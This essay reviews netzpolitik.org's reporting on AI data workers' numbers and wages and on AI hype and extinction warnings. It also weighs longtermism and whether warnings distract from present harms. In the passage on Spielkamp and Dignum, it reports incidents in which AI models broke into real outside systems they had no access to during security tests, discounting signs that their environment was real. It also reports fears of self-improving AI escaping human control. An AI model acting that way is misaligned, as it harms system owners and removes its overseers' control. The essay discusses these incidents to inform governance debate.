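In the 2024 interview, Miceli credits the World Bank with an estimate of 154 to 435 million data workers worldwide. But the Bank's report, *Working Without Borders* (Datta, Rong and colleagues, 2023), estimated the number of online gig workers, who include freelance programmers and writers as well as people who tag images.

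The lower figure comes from website traffic and data scraped from platforms, and leaves out China. The upper one comes from a survey in 17 countries and includes marginal gig workers, whom the World Bank's *Working Without Borders* defines as people who do gig work for under ten hours a week and earn under a quarter of their income from it. Without secondary and marginal workers, the survey estimate is 132.5 million. Nobody knows what share of the workers in any of these figures do data work.

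The count is also too narrow because it covers online gigs but not staff who work in outsourcing firms' offices. Only three of the 67 people who told Pidoux and colleagues where they worked had been fully remote.

SUPERRR Lab repeats the mistake in EDRi's *Artificial intelligence is not as artificial as you might think* (2025), and Zerr and colleagues repeat a vaguer version of it, referring to "online or data work". AWU-CWA and TechEquity, who looked only at the companies that build the large general models, guess that these companies rely on tens of thousands of data workers, but acknowledge that no public data can confirm or refute this. Miceli gave the figure in netzpolitik.org's interview, but the editors could have caught the mistake, since the subtitle of the Bank's report refers to "online gig work".

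### Checking the wages

The wage claims are better supported. In the survey by Pidoux and colleagues, 58 people, nearly all in Kenya, answered the question on pay, and 34 of them had earned between 251 and 500 dollars a month. At eight hours a day and 22 days a month, that is roughly 1.40 to 2.80 dollars an hour, which is consistent with Miceli's figure of 2 dollars. Kinyua's 250 dollars a month would come to about 1.40 an hour. The paper gives the share earning 500 dollars or less as 72 percent, but this omits the five people who earned under 100. Including them raises the share to 81 percent. Neither this survey nor the American one covers Argentina.

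Other parts of the paper should be read with more care. It lists about three million employees for one contractor, Africashore, which would make it a larger employer than Walmart. Although the survey is independent of netzpolitik.org and Miceli, five of the paper's eight authors belong to the African Content Moderators Union, which also distributed the questionnaire. The authors say their sample isn't representative.

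Fairwork is further removed from the workers' campaigns and also interviews managers. It has rated four of the 30 contractors on Silva's list, and all scored below 5 out of 10. Only two guaranteed the minimum wage.

Silva asked the companies for comment. Amazon pointed to its supply chain standards, which require safe conditions and respectful treatment. Appen said that its new rates bring everyone to at least the local minimum wage, and that people on sensitive projects can get psychological support. Scale AI called Fairwork's rating "overly subjective". It said that Remotasks workers choose their own hours and that safeguards keep their earnings at or above the local minimum wage.

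Kanyugi's experience of Remotasks was different. He joined in 2020 and at first made 10 to 20 dollars an hour. As more people signed up, his pay fell to 2 dollars for three hours' work, or nothing if the client rejected it. Scale AI may have added its safeguards since then, but outsiders can't easily check unless the company says whether its minimum hourly wage covers waiting time and rejected work.

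### Is two dollars a lot in Kenya?

Defenders of these jobs say they pay more than the local alternatives, and for some people they clearly do. Kanyugi has a degree in economics, but he sold clothes on the street and looked after animals before he found data work. Arets notes that 12 million young Africans enter the labour market every year, for 3 million formal jobs. The World Bank's researchers argued that online gig work brings young people, women and the low-skilled into the economy. The sociologist Casilli replied in *Does the World Really Have 435 Million Online Gig Workers?* (2023) that it carries the same risks as informal work always has, and that nobody should present it as a cure.

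Miceli told Dachwitz that people should stop asking whether 2 dollars is a lot of money in Kenya and ask why companies with billions in revenue don't pay more. That changes the question from whether the worker gains anything to whether she gets a fair share. It doesn't refute the argument about alternatives, because a job can easily leave her better off without giving her a fair share. Comparing the wages with average Kenyan earnings, which Pidoux and colleagues put at 590 dollars a month, doesn't help either, since an unemployed graduate isn't choosing between data work and an average job.

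The harder problem for Miceli is that clients can leave, as Google left Appen. If Kenyan wages doubled, some of the work would probably move to another country. Kinyua seems to think Kenya has more bargaining power than this suggests. In the AI Now interview, she compares the country's educated, English-speaking young people to a cake that the president gives away when he could sell it.

But the argument about local alternatives only concerns the level of pay. It doesn't justify leaving waiting time unpaid, or letting a moderator believe she isn't allowed to tell a therapist what she has seen.

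### Who speaks, and who doesn't

Workers in the Data Workers' Inquiry choose their own topics, and the project openly takes their side. In *Data Workers' Inquiry*, an essay on the project's site, Sachenbacher presents the project as a tool for collective organising. The workers' testimony is good evidence that a practice exists and of how it works from the inside. An outside researcher might never have thought to ask the Syrian refugees whether they recognised the landscape. But the testimony can't show how common a practice is among the industry's hundreds of companies.

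People with a grievance have more reason to take part in surveys, which would make conditions look worse than they are. Of the 81 people in the survey by Pidoux and colleagues, 67 had no job at the time, and the five union members who co-wrote the paper all link the end of their contracts to retaliation for their advocacy. But many Americans in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey valued the flexible hours and being able to work from home, especially those with an illness or disability, and one said the job "could be perfect" if the employer fixed its problems.

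Fear has the opposite effect. Most members of the Data Labelers Association keep their membership secret, according to Kanyugi, and the workers with the strictest agreements or the least secure visas are the least likely to talk to a researcher. The testimony doesn't show which effect is larger. A random sample from the contractors' lists of workers could show this, but the contractors have little reason to share those lists. Zerr and colleagues asked the German government whether it would collect separate statistics on data work, or at least commission a study.

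## AI hype and warnings of human extinction

AI companies say little about their data workers but a lot about what their systems can do, or might soon do to humanity. netzpolitik.org's writers often call this hype, and they use the word for three complaints: people exaggerate AI's abilities, the companies profit from warning about their own products, and talk of human extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. Each complaint could be right without the others. For example, a company can profit from a warning that is true, and an exaggerated warning may distract nobody.

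### "Already next year"

In a budget speech in May 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that people had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she added.

In November, 73 scientists signed an open letter from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties asking her to withdraw the statement (MLex, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*, 2025). They had learned from the Commission, after a long wait, that she had relied on Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. The scientists called the three men's claims "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology" (letter reproduced in the blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)*, 2025) and wanted her to seek impartial scientific evidence instead (RTÉ, *Scientists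 call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*). A week later the letter had more than 200 signatures, and Shrishak and Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, complained that the Commission relies on American tech executives when it makes AI policy.

netzpolitik.org took the scientists' side in a commentary whose headline called von der Leyen a parrot of the tech bosses. It urged the EU to watch for what is going wrong with AI instead of kissing the bosses' feet.

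The complaint about von der Leyen's sources was fair. Her old date of 2050 was at least close to what researchers thought. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. Von der Leyen replaced 2050 with a date from people who sell AI. But sellers can be right, and the "next year" she gave is now almost over.

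She was close to right about mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best solution to certain hard problems. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong author djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than from 1992 through 2025. Goudarzi (2023) had written in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that language models "aren't very good at innovating". That view was common at the time but is no longer tenable for mathematics.

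AI models do less well at office work. The research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. None met the standard it expects of its employees on any task, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent of that standard and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to pick out the key findings. Part of the reason is probably that developers have no check for whether a report has found the point that matters that is as reliable as a computer's line-by-line check of a proof, which lets them train models automatically on whether they got the proof right.

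"Human reasoning" is too vague to settle who was right. Still, von der Leyen's forecast has held up better than the letter suggested it would, even though she had poor grounds for it at the time.

The outlet's criticism works better against promises about particular products and policies. In 2024 it reported that Amazon's supposedly automatic supermarket checkouts relied on workers in India, which Amazon disputed. In November 2026, *KI-Torschlusspanik* (roughly, "fear of missing the AI boat"; Menhard, 2026) reported on the German government's digital summit, where digital minister Karsten Wildberger said AI could be the country's "comeback". State secretary Thomas Jarzombek spoke of charging the federal administration's processes "90 percent with AI" by 2030. Menhard traces the number to a government task force's report, which sets a much smaller goal. It wants more than 90 percent of federal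 agencies to use at least one AI application productively, which an agency with hundreds of procedures could do with a single tool that summarises files.

### Who gains from a warning?

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk (the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future), published an open letter. It asked AI developers to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. By the end of the month it had more than 1,800 signatures, including that of Elon Musk, whose foundation was a major donor to the institute, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

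netzpolitik.org responded with "Opfer des Hypes" ("victims of the hype"), whose introduction called the demand "bullshit" in several respects. The headline suggests that the signatories had fallen for the companies' sales talk, which is a milder charge than doing the selling. Some of the experts cited in the letter were no happier. Reuters found four who objected to it. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, thought the letter asserted priorities that benefited the institute's supporters.

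The letter probably didn't serve OpenAI, the leading company, which would have lost its head start in a pause. It might have helped Musk, who had registered his own AI company that month, but nobody paused.

The 2024 "Degitalisierung" column "Infinite Money Glitch" went further than the 2023 article by describing warnings about AI's dangers as part of the industry's absurd marketing. The idea is that a product dangerous enough to end the world must be very powerful, which impresses customers and investors. Frightened politicians may also ask the companies for advice, or write rules that only large firms can afford to follow.

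By September 2026, the warnings netzpolitik.org covered were coming from the chief executives themselves. Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development, and Altman and Musk backed him. Lagozinski (2026) reported in the taz article *Debatte über künstliche Intelligenz* that experts doubted the companies' altruism. On the same day, netzpolitik.org published *Künstliche Intelligenz ist kein Naturereignis* ("AI is not a natural event"), the guest commentary by Matthias Spielkamp of the research and advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch.

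As Spielkamp summarises the essay, Amodei fears that a swarm of AI systems could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months, and that self-improving systems could escape human control. Spielkamp considers this partly a boast. He quotes the tech critic Brian Merchant, who asks whether such warnings are hype, a real cause for concern or a sign that the companies have too much power, and answers "yes". Spielkamp also accepts that current AI acts more autonomously than a calculator and can therefore do more damage.

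Spielkamp bases his main argument on a point by Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University. A system that hacks, acquires resources or improves itself needs computing power, energy, money and access rights, all of which people grant it. If a system with wide powers then operates without supervision, the people in charge have failed to govern it, and nobody should describe that failure as a property of the technology. Spielkamp concludes that they should answer for it in court. He writes that American prosecutors have threatened activists with draconian sentences under computer crime law, but apparently nobody is threatening OpenAI's staff after their AI entered another company's systems. He also compares AI with nuclear weapons. After coming close to nuclear war several times, people built better controls and never held the warheads responsible.

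This argument is weakest where it moves from granting a system resources to controlling what the system does with them. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. A human mistake made the break-ins possible, as Dignum would expect. But the owners of those systems had granted no access, and the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. The staff had enabled something they neither intended nor foresaw. Nuclear powers fitted their warheads with electronic locks because they didn't want to rely on supervising soldiers, even though warheads don't act on their own. Someone who takes governance seriously therefore also has to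 ask whether the technical controls work.

Amodei hardly treats AI as a natural event either. In the passage Spielkamp quotes, Amodei says developers should pursue self-improvement, if at all, only with the greatest caution, which is a demand on companies. The two men disagree more about who should enforce that demand. Spielkamp's legal point gets stronger if Amodei is right, because there is more reason to hold a maker liable for a more dangerous product.

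A company that made a large sacrifice because of its own warning would be easier to believe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced in November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project's forecasters estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A sceptic could call the delay publicity that required little sacrifice, but the short postponement probably also reflects how little one company can achieve alone while its smaller experiments and its rivals' work continue. That would be an argument for binding rules.

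People's motives don't show whether the warnings are true. In September the UN's human rights chief, who doesn't sell AI, also said that AI poses an existential risk to humanity, according to Euronews' *UN-Menschenrechtschef* (2026). netzpolitik.org has itself used its scepticism to raise money, in a late 2023 appeal that described AI as a bubbling source of bullshit and asked readers for donations to counter it.

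The newsroom's tone has changed since then. Two weeks after Spielkamp's text, staff writer Tomas Rudl argued in *Verantwortungslose KI-Panik* (2026) ("irresponsible AI panic") that people should slowly start to take the executives seriously, but not at their word. He begins with AI breaking into government websites and other companies, and leaves open whether an apocalypse is near. He worries more about the conduct of the companies, which have absorbed practically all of humanity's digitised knowledge and are selling it back. He also cites a study that puts planned spending on American data centres at an average of 3.6 percent of the country's GDP. If the investment fails, Rudl expects the public to pay, as it did for the banks.

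Rudl is less convincing on Alex Karp, head of the software company Palantir, who suggested nationalising AI companies because otherwise all his customers would sue. Rudl objects that private firms want states to carry the risk while they keep the profits, but nationalisation would normally take the profits too. The objection fits Palantir better than the companies that make the models, since Palantir could keep building products with those models while the state owned their makers.

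### Longtermism and its critics

Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority. In 2023 Esther Menhard interviewed the philosopher Émile P. Torres, a fierce critic of longtermism, in *An odd and peculiar ideology*. Torres used to write for the Future of Life Institute.

Torres traces longtermism to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good with limited money and time. The movement first focused on global poverty. Then some of its members read Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", which describes how many people could live if humanity settled space. According to Torres, the Virgo Supercluster, a vast group of galaxies, could hold 10²³ biological humans, and the universe could hold 10⁵⁸ people if most of them lived in computer simulations.

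Expected value is the good an action would do multiplied by the probability that it works, so numbers this large outweigh everything else in the calculation. Torres compares the 1.3 billion people now in poverty with 0.0001 percent of the 10⁵⁸ future people, which is 10⁵² people. An action that would help all 10⁵² but had only one chance in 10²⁴ of working would still help 10²⁸ people on average, far more than ending poverty today with certainty.

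Torres sees two dangers in this reasoning. It can make any problem that wouldn't end humanity look trivial, including climate change that kills tens of millions. Bostrom described past disasters such as the Second World War as "mere ripples on the great sea of life". The reasoning could also lead a true believer to violence, because someone who thinks a few people stand between humanity and a nearly infinite amount of happiness might decide to kill them.

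The quotation supports the worry about trivialising, but the arithmetic holds only for people who count possible future lives the same as existing ones and will bet on tiny probabilities. Many longtermists hesitate to do one or both. The worry about violence also depends on the premise that good ends justify terrible means. William MacAskill, the best-known longtermist after Bostrom, rejects that premise in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Torres names no longtermist who has killed for the cause, and a fanatic could reason the same way about climate change.

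The interview includes none of these replies. Menhard mostly asks for explanations, calls one answer "very concerning" and titles part of her introduction "An inhumane ideology".

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru later made a wider argument, that longtermism belongs to a bundle of seven related ideologies, including transhumanism and effective altruism. They call the bundle TESCREAL, after the initials, and argue that it has roots in eugenics and drives the race to build general AI. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* (2024), an essay in the magazine Asterisk, the writer Ozy Brennan replied that the label lumps together movements that share some history and members but disagree about a great deal. On AI, for instance, some of these people want to build superintelligence as fast as possible and others want to stop it.

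People can worry about extinction without accepting longtermism. If AI had a 1 percent chance of killing everyone alive, the expected toll would be about 80 million people, roughly as many as died in the Second World War, without counting future people. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley similarly argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023) that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending far more on prevention. The dispute is then about whether the 1 percent is realistic, and refuting Bostrom's population figures doesn't help answer that.

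### Do the warnings distract anyone?

In May 2023, Goudarzi quoted the complaint that the industry shouts "Look a monster!" to distract people from its data theft, energy use and biased systems. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments, a total of 10,800 participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or stressed its benefits, and then said how much various risks worried them.

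The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias, which concerned participants much more than extinction did throughout. That is good evidence against the idea that the public can worry about only one risk at a time. But the experiments measured opinions shortly after people had read a few headlines, not the effects of years of coverage or how ministers and editors divide their time. They therefore don't address Dignum's complaint, which Spielkamp passes on, that she spends a lot of time every day answering journalists who ask when AI will take control.

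Politicians could in principle be distracted even if voters aren't. Rudl gives the example of von der Leyen's State of the Union speech in September 2026, in which she pointed to the dangers of self-learning AI and praised the EU's AI Act as a step towards a safety net. She left out that the EU had agreed in May to limit the Act's requirements for high-risk applications, and that the Commission had withdrawn its proposal for an AI liability directive the year before. The example shows that a politician can warn about AI while weakening the rules for it, but not that the warning caused or even helped the weakening, which had come first.

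International declarations also fit the complaint only partly. After the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, a netzpolitik.org analysis found a "dangerous gap" in the joint declaration by the EU and 28 states. The declaration warned of catastrophic harm, but it also named bias, privacy and human rights as problems for governments to address.

In July 2026 the outlet covered another international document, the first report of the UN's scientific panel on AI, with little of its usual suspicion. Baack (2026) wrote in the introduction to *Wir können nicht mehr sagen, wir hätten von nichts gewusst* ("we can no longer say we knew nothing") that the report shows regulation failing to keep pace with AI's rapid development. This is close to the picture of AI as a force of nature that Spielkamp attacked on the same site ten weeks later. Salvaggio (2026) found the same problem in the panel's definition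 of AI, which leaves out the people who develop and train the systems, in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*. He credits the report with one sensible sentence, which attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment.

The outlet's coverage of the 2026 re:publica conference featured the journalist Karen Hao. Her book *Empire of AI* (2025) compares the big AI companies to colonial empires that take other people's data and labour. In her view, people who promise paradise and people who predict doom both believe in all-powerful AI, and both can use this belief to justify leaving control of the technology to a few.

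Optimism about AI can also distract from its present harms, even without warnings of extinction. At the German digital summit, Wildberger said that people shouldn't overrate the risks and called for looser EU rules. The organisers moved civil society critics to side events or didn't invite them, and Menhard heard nobody on the programme mention AI's electricity and water use.
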